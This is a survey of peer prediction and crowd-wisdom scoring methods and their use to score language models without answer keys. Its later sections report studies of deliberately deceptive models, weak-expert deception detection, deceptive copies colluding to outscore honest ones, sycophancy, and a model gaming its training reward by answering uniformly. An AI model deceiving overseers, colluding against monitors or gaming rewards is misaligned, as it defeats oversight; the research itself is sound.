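Each respondent answers a question, then predicts what share of respondents will give each possible answer. The organiser needs no answer key and, unlike the center in Miller and colleagues' method, doesn't need to know how common or how reliable the respondents' signals are.

The answer earns an information score:

information score = ln(actual share giving that answer / geometric mean of the forecasts for it)

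An answer that 20% of people give scores well if they forecast 10%, and one that 80% give scores badly if they forecast 90%.

The forecast earns a separate score, which adds up the following over all the possible answers:

forecast score = sum of [actual share × ln(forecast share / actual share)]

The forecast score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. It equals the logarithmic scoring rule averaged over everyone's answers, plus an amount the respondent can't influence, so an honest forecast has the highest expected score. The respondent's total score is the information score plus α times the forecast score, where α is any positive weight the organiser chooses.

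The information score rewards honesty because people reasonably treat what they have seen as evidence of what others have seen. In the running example from the last section (10% of claims true, signals right 80% of the time), a rater who sees "yes" expects 38.5% of the others to say "yes", while one who sees "no" expects only 21.6%. The rater who saw "yes" thinks most people probably saw "no" and made the lower forecast, and so expects the average forecast to be about 28%, below the 38.5% this rater expects to say "yes". A rater who saw "no" likewise expects 78% of the others to say "no" and the average forecast for "no" to be 75%.

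With a large number of honest raters, the information scores are:

| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false | Expected by a rater who saw "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying "yes" | 0.85 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| Saying "no" | −1.17 | 0.07 | −0.31 |

Output agreement would reward this rater for saying "no", but the truth serum rewards saying "yes".

It can also reward experts who reject a common misconception. Suppose 90% of respondents believe a false claim and forecast that 97% will say "yes", while the other 10% are experts who say "no" and forecast that 90% will say "yes". The geometric mean of the forecasts for "no" is about 3.4%, so the experts' information score is ln(0.10/0.034) ≈ 1.08, while everyone else's is −0.07. The experts' forecasts are also more accurate.

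Prelec proved that if α is 1 and everyone is honest, total scores rank respondents by how much probability they gave to the true state of the world. So under ideal conditions the method measures accuracy without a reference, and can be used to grade respondents as well as motivate them. When a claim in the running example is true, raters who saw "yes" score 0.49 in total and raters who saw "no" score −1.95. The gap of 2.43 equals ln(0.308/0.027), where 0.308 and 0.027 are the probabilities that the two kinds of rater gave to the claim being true.

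Those conditions are demanding. There must be enough respondents that no single answer changes the share giving each response. Respondents must have a common prior: before receiving their own signals, they must agree on how likely each state of the world is and how likely each signal is in each state. Respondents who received different signals must also hold different beliefs about how others will answer. If people who loved a film and people who hated it all forecast an even split, neither group has reason to expect its own answer to be surprisingly common.

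A common prior is probably the hardest of these to find in practice. After seeing "yes", the rater from the last section who thinks only 2% of claims are true would expect a higher information score for answering "no" (−0.02) than for answering "yes" (−0.11). Uninformative equilibria also remain, although Prelec proved that none has higher expected information scores than honesty.

### Choosing the answer that beats its forecast

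The same two questions can also help find the right answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more common than respondents predicted.

The main example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% say "yes" and the average forecast was that 75% would. Then 35% say "no", which is more than the 25% forecast, so "no" wins.

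To see why this works, suppose respondents know that 65% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia weren't the capital and 90% would if it were. They don't know whether it is, so each forecasts a "yes" share between those figures. If on average they give Philadelphia a 40% chance of being the capital, their average forecast is 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 90% = 75%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the actual share is 65%, which is lower than any uncertain person's forecast. If it were the capital, the share would be 90%, higher than all those forecasts. Most people say "yes" in either case, so only comparing the actual share with the forecasts shows whether Philadelphia is the capital.

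Asking people how confident they are doesn't do the same job. Prelec and colleagues prove this with a pair of imaginary questions on which ideally rational people give identical votes and identical confidence:

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Say "yes" | 67%, each two-thirds sure | 67%, each two-thirds sure |
| Say "no" | 33%, each five-sixths sure | 33%, each five-sixths sure |
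| Share who would say "yes" if the truth were the opposite | 95% | 17% |
| Average forecast for "yes" | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | no | yes |

No formula that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right, since those inputs are the same for both. The forecasts differ because people know something about how the votes would have gone in the other case.

With more than two options, several answers can be more popular than forecast, so a refined rule multiplies each answer's share by a sum with one term for every option. For answer k and option i, the term is the share that people who chose k forecast for i, divided by the share that people who chose i forecast for k. In the Philadelphia example, suppose "yes" voters forecast 78% for "yes" and "no" voters forecast 70%. Then "yes" gets 0.65 × (1 + 0.22/0.70) ≈ 0.85 and "no" gets 0.35 × (1 + 0.70/0.22) ≈ 1.46, so "no" wins again.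 The proof for several options assumes that the people who choose an answer give it more probability than others do.

### What the experiments found

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items in seven studies. Three groups of students judged whether the largest city in each US state was its capital. Online workers answered 80 trivia questions, and 25 dermatologists judged whether pictures of 80 skin lesions showed cancer. Twenty art professionals and 20 graduate students estimated the prices of 90 artworks.

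Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. Where respondents had also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. Errors fell most on state capitals, by 48%, and by 14% on trivia.

The capitals questions suited the rule unusually well. Each named the state's largest city, which people often mistake for the capital, as with Philadelphia, and someone who knows the real capital can easily predict that mistake. For 81% of the trivia questions, the average forecast was between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of the questions in the other studies. When forecasts are that close to an even split, the rule seldom overturns a majority.

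The artwork results show how a majority can be less accurate than its members. Most people know that few artworks sell for more than $30,000, so they guess low when they don't recognise a piece. A majority vote then counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of judging it to be worth more than $30,000, but the professionals' majority did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

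Later results have been more modest. Rutchick and colleagues (2020) used the rule to forecast football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. The rule did only slightly better than other ways of combining forecasts, even with respondents who had shown they were knowledgeable. Small tests can also miss a real advantage. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues with ideal respondents, majority voting was right 86% of the time and the rule was almost infallible in large groups. Yet tests with 50 questions and 30 people showed a statistically significant difference only about 40% of the time.

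### Which minorities the rule vindicates

The rule can overturn a majority when some people know the answer and realise that most others don't. If nobody knows that Pennsylvania's capital is Harrisburg, no way of counting their answers will reveal it. Prelec and colleagues accept this limit and suggest asking what is more likely "given current evidence".

The method can also fail when an informed minority overestimates how many others share its knowledge. Suppose the 65% who say "yes" forecast 80% for "yes", while the 35% who know about Harrisburg assume that most people do and forecast 10%. The average forecast is 55.5%, so "yes" beats its forecast and wins. "No" would have won if the minority had forecast just over 37%, which is still well below the actual 65%.

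People who find the forecasting task too hard may write 50%. Prelec and colleagues point out that this only moves the result towards the majority's answer. However, if enough people do it, the rule can end up selecting that answer again. In the example with an average forecast of 75%, the rule would return to "yes" if more than 40% of respondents, spread evenly across both camps, wrote 50%.

More worryingly, the rule can select a minority's wrong answer. Suppose 5% of respondents believe the Earth is flat and correctly forecast that 5% will say so, while everyone else forecasts 1%. The average forecast for "flat" is 1.2%, below the actual 5%, so "flat" is the surprisingly popular answer. The theory excludes this case by assuming that everyone knows how common each answer would be in each state of the world, but real majorities often underestimate how many people hold fringe views. Testers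 should therefore treat an overturned majority as a reason to check the question, especially when few respondents gave the winning answer.

Respondents can also manipulate the result by understating how many others they expect to give the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying people according to their truth serum scores.

### A survey of researchers' misconduct

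The best-known use of the truth serum was in a survey on a subject people have good reason to lie about. For a paper published in 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec asked more than 2,000 psychologists whether they had ever used each of ten questionable research practices. The researchers promised every respondent a donation to charity, and told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, as scored by the truth serum.

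That group admitted to more. In it, 35% said they had reported an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it, compared with 27% of the control group, and 1.7% said they had falsified data, compared with 0.6%.

These differences suggest that the promise made some people more candid, but nobody knows how many of the psychologists had done these things. Treating higher figures as more honest assumes that people hide misconduct more often than they invent it, which is reasonable here but is not something the method establishes. The survey also can't separate the effect of the scoring formula from the effect of being told that a formula can detect lies, or correct for the psychologists who chose not to respond.

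In large online experiments by Frank and colleagues (2017), the truth serum also made survey answers more honest, according to *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). Researchers have devised many related methods since 2004, and a review by Lehmann (2024) suggests that simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

### Forecasting a skilled panel's forecast

Karger and colleagues wanted a simple method for forecasts that nobody can check, such as how many lives a policy would save or how many people pandemics will kill this century. Ordinary forecasting contests can't reward accuracy on such questions. Asking for one forecast if a policy passes and another if it doesn't wouldn't solve this, because governments are more likely to order people to wear masks when an epidemic is severe. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives could therefore predict more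 deaths with the order than without it.

In reciprocal scoring, the organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* argues that if the forecasters all expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

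The first experiment used ten questions that reality would soon settle, such as the oil price and the number of new Covid cases on 30 June 2021. The researchers randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One competed for $100 prizes by forecasting the outcomes accurately, one competed for the same prizes by matching a panel of "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), and one had no reward for accuracy. Each participant gave a middle estimate and four other points to show the range of likely outcomes. The table gives the median error of each group, on a scale where lower is better and the control group's standard deviation is 1:

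| Group | Error of middle estimates | Error of all five points |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Rewarded for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Rewarded for matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| 17 superforecasters, rewarded for matching the outcome | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On middle estimates, rewarding participants for matching the panel worked about as well as rewarding them for matching the outcome. On all five points, it worked slightly but significantly worse. Both rewards clearly worked better than no reward. However, participants in the panel group were told that being as accurate as possible was their best strategy, and the questions came with links to public data. The experiment shows that the panel reward makes people work at a forecast, but it hardly tests what they do when they know something the panel doesn't.

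In the second experiment, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated US Covid deaths with and without 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They thought a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would prevent the most deaths, more than 40,000 in 2020.

Karger and colleagues treat this convergence as a sign that the method gives stable answers, and some of the ranking fits later research. But two teams that read the same epidemiological models can share the same errors. Only the forecasts of deaths without any new policy could be checked against actual deaths, and they were far too low. The median forecast was about 280,000 deaths for 2020 and 110,000 for 2021. The actual figures were about 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for just the first nine months of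 2021. The typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance that deaths in all of 2021 would exceed 300,000.

### Whether forecasters suppress what they alone know

A forecaster paid to match a panel has a reason to leave out anything the panel won't have heard. Suppose published models predict 100,000 deaths, and a forecaster's own research, which is about as reliable, points to 140,000. Her best estimate is 120,000. She expects another forecaster's research to point to 120,000 on average, and she expects that forecaster to report the midpoint between 120,000 and the published figure, which is 110,000. She should therefore report 110,000. But if the others also move their forecasts towards the published figure, she should move hers further, and the only stable outcome is that everyone reports 100,000. Waggoner and Chen found this pull towards common knowledge in output agreement.

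The model in *Reciprocal Scoring* avoids this result because its forecasters start with no public estimate, so each one's best guess at what the others found is what she found herself. The model also assumes that forecasters care about the truth for its own sake, which would help in the example too. If they all care equally about the truth and the prize, the forecaster in the example reports about 113,000. If the prize matters four times as much to them as the truth, she reports about 107,000. A larger prize may lead to more research, but once there is a public estimate, it also makes people report less of what they find.

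Karger and colleagues respond to the objection by arguing that large teams make private information rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. With 12 people, roughly the size of the teams in their own experiment, the chance is 28%. Someone who finds the article also has to persuade teammates, because the prize depends on the team's median. The reply also doesn't apply to knowledge that others have almost no chance of finding, such as what someone learned on the job.

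The forecasters' own accounts show that the problem is real but perhaps not large. In an anonymous survey after the second experiment, 12 of 19 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average. All seven said one reason was that their own team's median, even if inaccurate, was a good guide to the other team's. Three said they might have had information that the other team lacked.

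Reciprocal scoring therefore seems best suited to questions where the evidence is public and the hard part is getting people to study it carefully. *Reciprocal Scoring* also suggests using it for long-term risks, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) develops that idea for threats to humanity's survival. For such risks, private information may matter less than mistakes that both teams share, which comparing the teams would not reveal.

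### Scoring against a later forecaster

The incentive to hide information would be weaker if whoever supplies the reference could first learn from the person being scored. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that works this way. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and report their own probability that the answer to a yes/no question is "yes". After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. When it closes, the last forecast takes the place of the true outcome.

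If the previous forecast was p, a forecaster reports q and the final forecast is r, the forecaster's payment is

r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This measures how much the forecaster improved on the previous forecast, judged against r. Someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the market closes at 80% and loses 0.17 if it closes at 40%. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so if everyone copies an uninformative forecast, the market pays nothing after the first report.

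The market gives a forecaster with private information a reason to reveal it. Later forecasters see that person's forecast, infer the information behind it, and use it in their own forecasts. If they do this correctly, the first forecaster's best guess at the final forecast is their honest probability.

But a forecaster whose report influences the reference can score better by misleading the person who supplies it. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster believes an event has a 49% chance, and the next person has almost no information of their own. If the forecaster is scored directly against the next person's forecast, reporting 49% earns −0.693. Reporting 99% raises the score to −0.055, because it persuades the next person to say about 99% too.

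The remedy is to score each forecaster only against a much later one, who has seen independent evidence from many others. That evidence gradually outweighs a false report. If each forecaster's private signal is right 80% of the time, the paper's formula requires at least six further signals before honesty is sure to be the best strategy. The last few forecasters don't have enough people after them, so they get a flat fee. To score about 50 people on average and pay six a flat fee, the organiser would close the market with probability 1/56 after each report.

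The organiser should score everyone against the same final forecast. If each person were instead scored against whoever came a fixed, even number of places later, forecasters could alternate between 0% and 100%. Each would then match their reference exactly while appearing to correct the person before, and the payments would have no limit.

The market handles private information better than reciprocal scoring does, provided later forecasters believe the report. Suppose someone has seen a confidential document that raises the probability from 50% to 90%. If later forecasters believe the report and the market closes at 90%, an honest report earns 0.37. If they treat it as a mistake and the market closes at 50%, the same report loses 0.51. Reporting 90% therefore has a higher expected score than leaving the forecast alone only if the chance of being believed is above 58%.

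Srinivasan and colleagues' proof rules out this doubt by assuming a common prior and perfectly rational forecasters, who can infer from each person's reported number exactly what that person saw. In practice, letting forecasters attach evidence to their reports would probably help, though not when the evidence is confidential.

Their proof also assumes that forecasters' signals are independent once the true answer is fixed. If everyone relies on the same faulty study, the many reports the final forecaster sees reflect only one piece of evidence, and the market pays people for repeating the study's error. Srinivasan and colleagues do not test the design on real forecasters, and they call such tests the most important next step. They also note that an organiser with a few trusted experts could have them forecast last, so that the reference would come from an expert rather than an ordinary participant.

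## Applying these methods to language models

Scores can replace payments when these methods are applied to language models, because developers can train a model to score higher and testers can rank models by their scores. Testers can also easily measure how much one answer reveals about another by running the same model with and without the first answer and comparing its predictions of the second.

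### Scoring an answer by what it reveals about others

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to long written answers. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model then predicts what one participant (the target) wrote. This model is called the expert, although it may be much weaker than the participants. It makes the prediction twice, first unaided and then after reading another participant's answer (the source). The source earns

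log Pr(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log Pr(Aₜ)

Here Aₛ is the source's answer and Aₜ is the target's. The score is positive if seeing the source's answer raises the probability the expert assigns to the target's answer. Every participant takes each role in turn, and its total is the sum of its scores as the source.

The expert supplies the forecasts that the center had to calculate in Miller and colleagues' scheme, so the tester doesn't need to know how the participants' answers are distributed. If the forecasts are accurate, the average score is the mutual information between the two answers.

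To obtain a forecast, the researchers show the expert three earlier questions with answers by two students, Alice and Bob. They then show it a new question with Alice's answer and calculate the probability it gives to the exact text of Bob's answer. A second prompt leaves out Alice's answers. Neither prompt requires the expert to judge which student is right.

Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems about this score. The first assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Under that assumption, honest answers and forecasts are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. The proof, like the one for Kong and Schoenebeck's scheme, relies on the fact that distorting an answer can't make it more informative.

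The second theorem allows beliefs to differ, as long as they are independent draws from one population. It needs two limits. I₀ caps how strongly one participant's answer can be tied to another's under any single set of beliefs, and L₀ caps how far two sets of beliefs can differ on the probability of an answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, nobody can then gain more than ε on average by being dishonest, provided that the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

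[16(I₀ + L₀)/ε] × log[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ]

where |A| is the number of possible answers. If I₀ + L₀ is 2, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and there are four possible answers, the formula asks for about 1,470 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to a thousand characters, it asks for about a million and a half of each. Smaller groups may be enough in practice, but the experiments used far fewer models than this, so the theorem can't vouch for their results.

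In both theorems, as in peer prediction among people, a sincere mistake counts as an honest answer.

### Restoring answers that a model could already give

The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. Qiu and colleagues took the questions from existing tests, rewrote them to require free-form answers, and used the stored answers only to check the results.

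In the training experiment, the researchers first damaged Llama 3.1 8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Four copies of the undamaged Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, then answered questions, and an expert with only 0.135 billion parameters scored the answers. The researchers trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of these answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a model choose the pairs by judging quality directly, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

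However, three of the four copies were honest, so a score that favoured the majority would also have picked out honest answers. The same training had little effect on a Llama model that had not been trained to deceive. The training seems to have brought back answers that a model could already give, without teaching it new ones.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt the user's opinion, is a similar problem, because the model often answers correctly when the user expresses no view. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the Bayesian truth serum to train against it in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. The model produced 64 responses to each true/false question, which included a user's opinion. Each response contained an answer and a forecast of how many people would say "true", and the reward was its truth serum score within the group of 64.

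Before training, the user's opinion changed 23% of the answers that SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, gave to 100 test questions. After training, it changed 4%, and the model's accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Most other models didn't improve in this way. On the same test, the rate of changed answers rose by between one and three percentage points for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. Even for SmolLM3, training on ordinary labelled examples reduced the rate to 1% with about one-eightieth of the computation, so the truth serum is attractive only where labels are scarce.

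When Mytsyk and colleagues left the forecast score out of the reward, the model learned to give the same answer to every question, which put its accuracy near 50%. Its answers no longer depended on the user's opinion, so this version had the largest drop in changed answers of the six they compared, under the prompt used in training. A developer who looked only at that measure would have chosen this version, even though it had reached an uninformative equilibrium.

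The experiments also support the theory only in part. Rewarding the forecasts alone reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full reward did, although the forecast score doesn't depend on the respondent's own answer. Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain this result.

### Detecting deception with a weak expert

More surprisingly, Qiu and colleagues found that the scores generally separated honest and deceptive versions of the same model more clearly when the expert was much smaller than the participants. They tested experts with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, and the method worked even when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Judge models that graded the answers from 1 to 10 did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size.

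Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how much the expert relies on the source's answer. An expert that can solve the problem can already predict fairly well what the target will write, so another answer adds little. A weak expert has to rely on the source's answer, so an honest answer improves its prediction a lot and a deceptive one makes it worse than it would for a strong expert. This widens the gap between the scores of honest and deceptive answers.

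The trend is far from smooth. The table shows how often the honest version of Qwen 2.5 7B outscored the deceptive version with each of six experts:

| Expert | Honest version scored higher |
|---|---|
| SmolLM 360M | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 80.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 44.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.3% |

The 3B expert did worse than a coin toss, though smaller and larger models from the same family did well. Qiu and colleagues advise trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best. That is sensible, but a tester still needs a small answer key.

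The score might also work merely by rewarding answers that resemble the majority's. To test this, the researchers mixed three honest and three deceptive models from different families. A second test used a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive. Smaller experts still did better in both tests.

In another, less reassuring experiment, four copies of Llama were the participants and Mistral 7B was the expert. A single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies still scored better when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. The theorems cover only one participant deceiving alone, so they don't settle what happens when a group deceives together.

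### Whether a higher score means a more accurate answer

A method can detect deliberate falsehoods and still be poor at measuring accuracy. Across the 85 domains, larger Llama models tended to earn higher scores than smaller ones, which is encouraging. But the correlation between average score and accuracy varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
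| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

On general knowledge, higher scores were associated with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues found that the method works better on reasoning than on recall, and they suggest that models' prior beliefs may differ less in scientific subjects.

Even the high correlations may partly reflect differences between domains, because each data point is one model's result in one domain, and some domains are both easier and more predictable than others. The researchers avoided this problem by comparing each pair of models within the same domain, and found that larger gaps in score tended to accompany larger gaps in accuracy.

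An individual answer's score is only weakly related to whether the answer is correct. The correlation was 0.19 with the best expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. A judge model of that size reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes/no outcome, but this explains only a small part of the shortfall. If the scores followed a bell curve and separated right from wrong answers perfectly, the correlation would be about 0.80 with half the answers right, and 0.58 with 90% right. The score may therefore be useful when averaged over many questions, but it is a poor way to grade a single answer.

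The arithmetic for one correct answer among several wrong ones shows why. Suppose that a question has two plausible answers. Three models share an error, and a fourth, the dissenter, is right. Before reading any answer, the expert gives the shared answer a probability of 0.5, and after reading an example of it, 0.8. The result depends on what the dissent reveals:

| | Dissent gives only its own answer | Dissent reveals where others go wrong |
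|---|---|---|
| Expert's probability for the shared answer after reading the dissent | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Dissenter's score | 3 × ln(0.2/0.5) = −2.75 | 3 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 1.01 |
| Score of each model that shares the error | 2 × ln(0.8/0.5) + ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.02 | 0.02 |

In the first case, the dissent leads the expert to predict that the other models will give the same answer. They give a different one, so the dissenter, the only correct model, ranks last by a wide margin. In the second case, the dissent includes a remark such as "it is tempting to add the two speeds here, but that is wrong". The expert can then predict that the others will make this mistake, and the dissenter ranks first.

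Neither calculation depends on the dissenter being right. A model with a different wrong answer would also score 1.01 if its text made the shared error equally predictable. The score is higher when a model's text helps predict what other models will write, and a correct answer raises it only if it helps with that prediction.

The dissenter also needs to be able to explain its answer. If each model can only pick one of two options, a consistent expert's initial probability for the shared answer must lie between its probabilities after seeing each option. If seeing the shared answer raises that probability, seeing the dissent must lower it, so a lone dissenter always gets a negative score.

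Even with an explanation, the dissenter could score higher by joining the others. If all four models gave the shared answer, each would score 3 × ln(0.8/0.5) = 1.41, compared with 1.01 for the explained dissent. The score can therefore rank the correct answer first but, when used as a training reward, still give models a higher reward for agreeing on the wrong one.

### Polling models and asking for forecasts

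The surprisingly popular rule gives a dissenting answer given without reasons a better chance of being chosen, because respondents predict the vote separately from giving their own answers. The rule works only if a minority knows the answer and expects to be outvoted. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, looked for such minorities among language models.

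Researchers tested five open models, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, on questions with two possible answers. There were 100 each on facts, common sense and future events, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model answered every question 25 times, and also reported its confidence and predicted how other models would answer. The researchers combined the answers in five ways: a majority vote, the single most confident answer, a vote weighted by confidence, a vote weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. None of these methods consistently improved accuracy, despite using 25 times as much compute as a single answer.

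On the factual questions, for example, majority voting raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20B from 74% to 80%, but changed the other four models' accuracy by about two points at most. Majority voting mainly amplifies a model's existing tendency. If each attempt at a question independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 25 attempts is right about 85% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority is right about 15% of the time.

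Some of the common-sense results look doubtful. A single answer from gpt-oss-120B was right 65% of the time on average, but its majority vote was right only 41% of the time. For both figures to be correct, at least 40% of its answers must have been right on the questions where the majority was wrong. Such close votes should be unstable, yet changing the randomness setting altered only 1.5% of the majority answers to the common-sense questions across the models. A fault in how the program read or counted the answers seems more likely than a real drop of 24 points.

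On Humanity's Last Exam, reversing the surprisingly popular rule by always choosing the answer that was less popular than forecast would have been right 80% of the time. But single answers from these models were right only 10% to 28% of the time, so reversing almost any verdict based on them would also have been right most of the time. Reversing gpt-oss-120B's majority vote would have been right 91% of the time.

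The exam's creators had rejected questions that leading models answered correctly, so many of the remaining questions have tempting wrong answers. With only 35 questions of this kind, the reversal is weak evidence of a defect specific to the surprisingly popular rule. It is still a problem in practice, because a tester without an answer key can't know whether the signal favors right or wrong answers.

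For future events, every method was correct about half the time, as were single answers, which suggests that the models had no useful information about the outcomes.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested models on questions with no right answers. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asked models to respond to each with A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for two models favouring the same letter, so the models must have reacted in similar ways to features of the strings.

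Several peer prediction methods would reward this meaningless agreement. If the models use the four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 means they agree 26 percentage points more often than they would by chance. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, each would earn 0.26 points per bonus question, four times what the honest raters earned for checking claims in the running example.

The models were also much better at predicting one another's answers than at recognising the truth. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using these predictions to decide which questions need outside evidence, rather than to choose an answer.

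Liu (2026), in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, reached a similar conclusion after four models judged 871 code review items. Every version of the truth serum, including the surprisingly popular rule, was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. The p-value for the surprisingly popular rule was 0.0078, which is the chance that eight coin tosses all land the same way. That would fit a rule that overturned only eight majority verdicts, all of them correct.

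The truth serum did improve calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. It reduced calibration error by 21% to 32% compared with majority voting. A unanimous vote looks certain even when all the judges make the same mistake, and the truth serum makes such extreme confidence more moderate. Liu attributes the small loss of accuracy to the same adjustment. A tester could reasonably keep the majority's verdicts and use the truth serum to decide which ones a person should check.

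### When information about other models helps

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Beyond Majority Voting*. They calculated how often each pair of models agreed across a large batch of answers, and used this to estimate each model's accuracy without an answer key or asking the models for forecasts.

The estimate relies on the independent-errors formula used earlier for scoring a model against an imperfect key. Suppose that three models answer a four-option test. The first agrees with the second on 72.7% of questions and with the third on 55.3%, and the second and third agree on 50.7%. If their errors are independent and all three beat guessing, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 60%. Each model's vote then gets the weight

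ln[(K − 1)x/(1 − x)]

where x is its accuracy and K is the number of options. The weights here are 3.3, 2.5 and 1.5, so the first model's answer wins when all three disagree. Ai and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers is more accurate on average, provided the accuracies are known and the errors are independent. If two models share many mistakes, however, they agree more often, and the method may take this as a sign of accuracy and give them too much weight.

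The researchers tested 16 panels of four models on three datasets: MMLU, UltraFeedback (pairs of responses, where the model must pick the better one) and records from an Indian health programme for mothers. Estimating the weights from agreement rates beat majority voting in 47 of the 48 combinations of panel and dataset. These are the results for the four strongest models:

| Dataset | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Best single model |
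|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Health programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

These gains contradict the negative results less than they seem to. Ai and colleagues used between about 12,000 and 110,000 questions per dataset. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used at most 100, which gives a margin of error of eight or nine points, so they could easily have missed a gain of one point.

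The panels also differed in how much they could gain from weighting, which helps when some members are clearly better than others, whereas 25 answers from one model should all get equal weight. Much of the gain comes from discounting weak models. On UltraFeedback, a panel that included GPT-3.5 and a Llama with 1 billion parameters improved from 67.2% to 71.2%. Another member, Qwen 2.5 14B, was right about 72% of the time on its own. A tester who knew which model was best could have used it alone, but it is useful to find that out without an answer key.

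How well the surprisingly popular rule works depends on the task. Using conditional frequencies in place of forecasts, it beat majority voting for 15 of the 16 panels on UltraFeedback but lost for all 16 on MMLU. The rule is designed to correct wrong majorities, but the panels' majority votes on MMLU were right between 78% and 90% of the time, so there were few to correct and many chances to overturn a correct answer.

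On UltraFeedback, four voters choosing between two options often split evenly. Majority voting then picks at random, so even a slightly informative rule can do better. The labels are also GPT-4's preferences, so "accuracy" on this dataset is agreement with a reference model. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the rule finds correct answers.

None of these methods did well when strong models made the same error. On nearly 14,000 MMLU questions where at least two of the four strongest models chose the same wrong option, majority voting was right 17.2% of the time. The weighted vote did better but was still right only 24.8% of the time.

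Shared errors also help explain why Qiu and colleagues had better results. In most of their experiments, some models deliberately gave false answers while others answered honestly, so the panel already had the knowledge needed to correct the false answers. A panel lacks that knowledge when every model sincerely makes the same mistake.

### Scoring judges and free text without a key

Judge models can also score one another. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to generate answers and three others to judge whether they are correct. For each pair of judges, the researchers split the questions into two sets. A set's value is *ad* − *bc*, where *a* is the number of answers both judges pass, *d* is the number both fail, and *b* and *c* are the numbers that only the first judge and only the second judge pass. Each judge's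 score from the pair is the product of the two sets' values.

Suppose two judges agree on every answer in two sets of four, passing two and failing two each time. Each set has a value of 2 × 2 = 4, so each judge's score is 4 × 4 = 16. If one judge passed everything, both sets would have a value of zero, and so would the score. Over several rounds, each judge becomes more likely to give verdicts that score higher, though the underlying model does not change.

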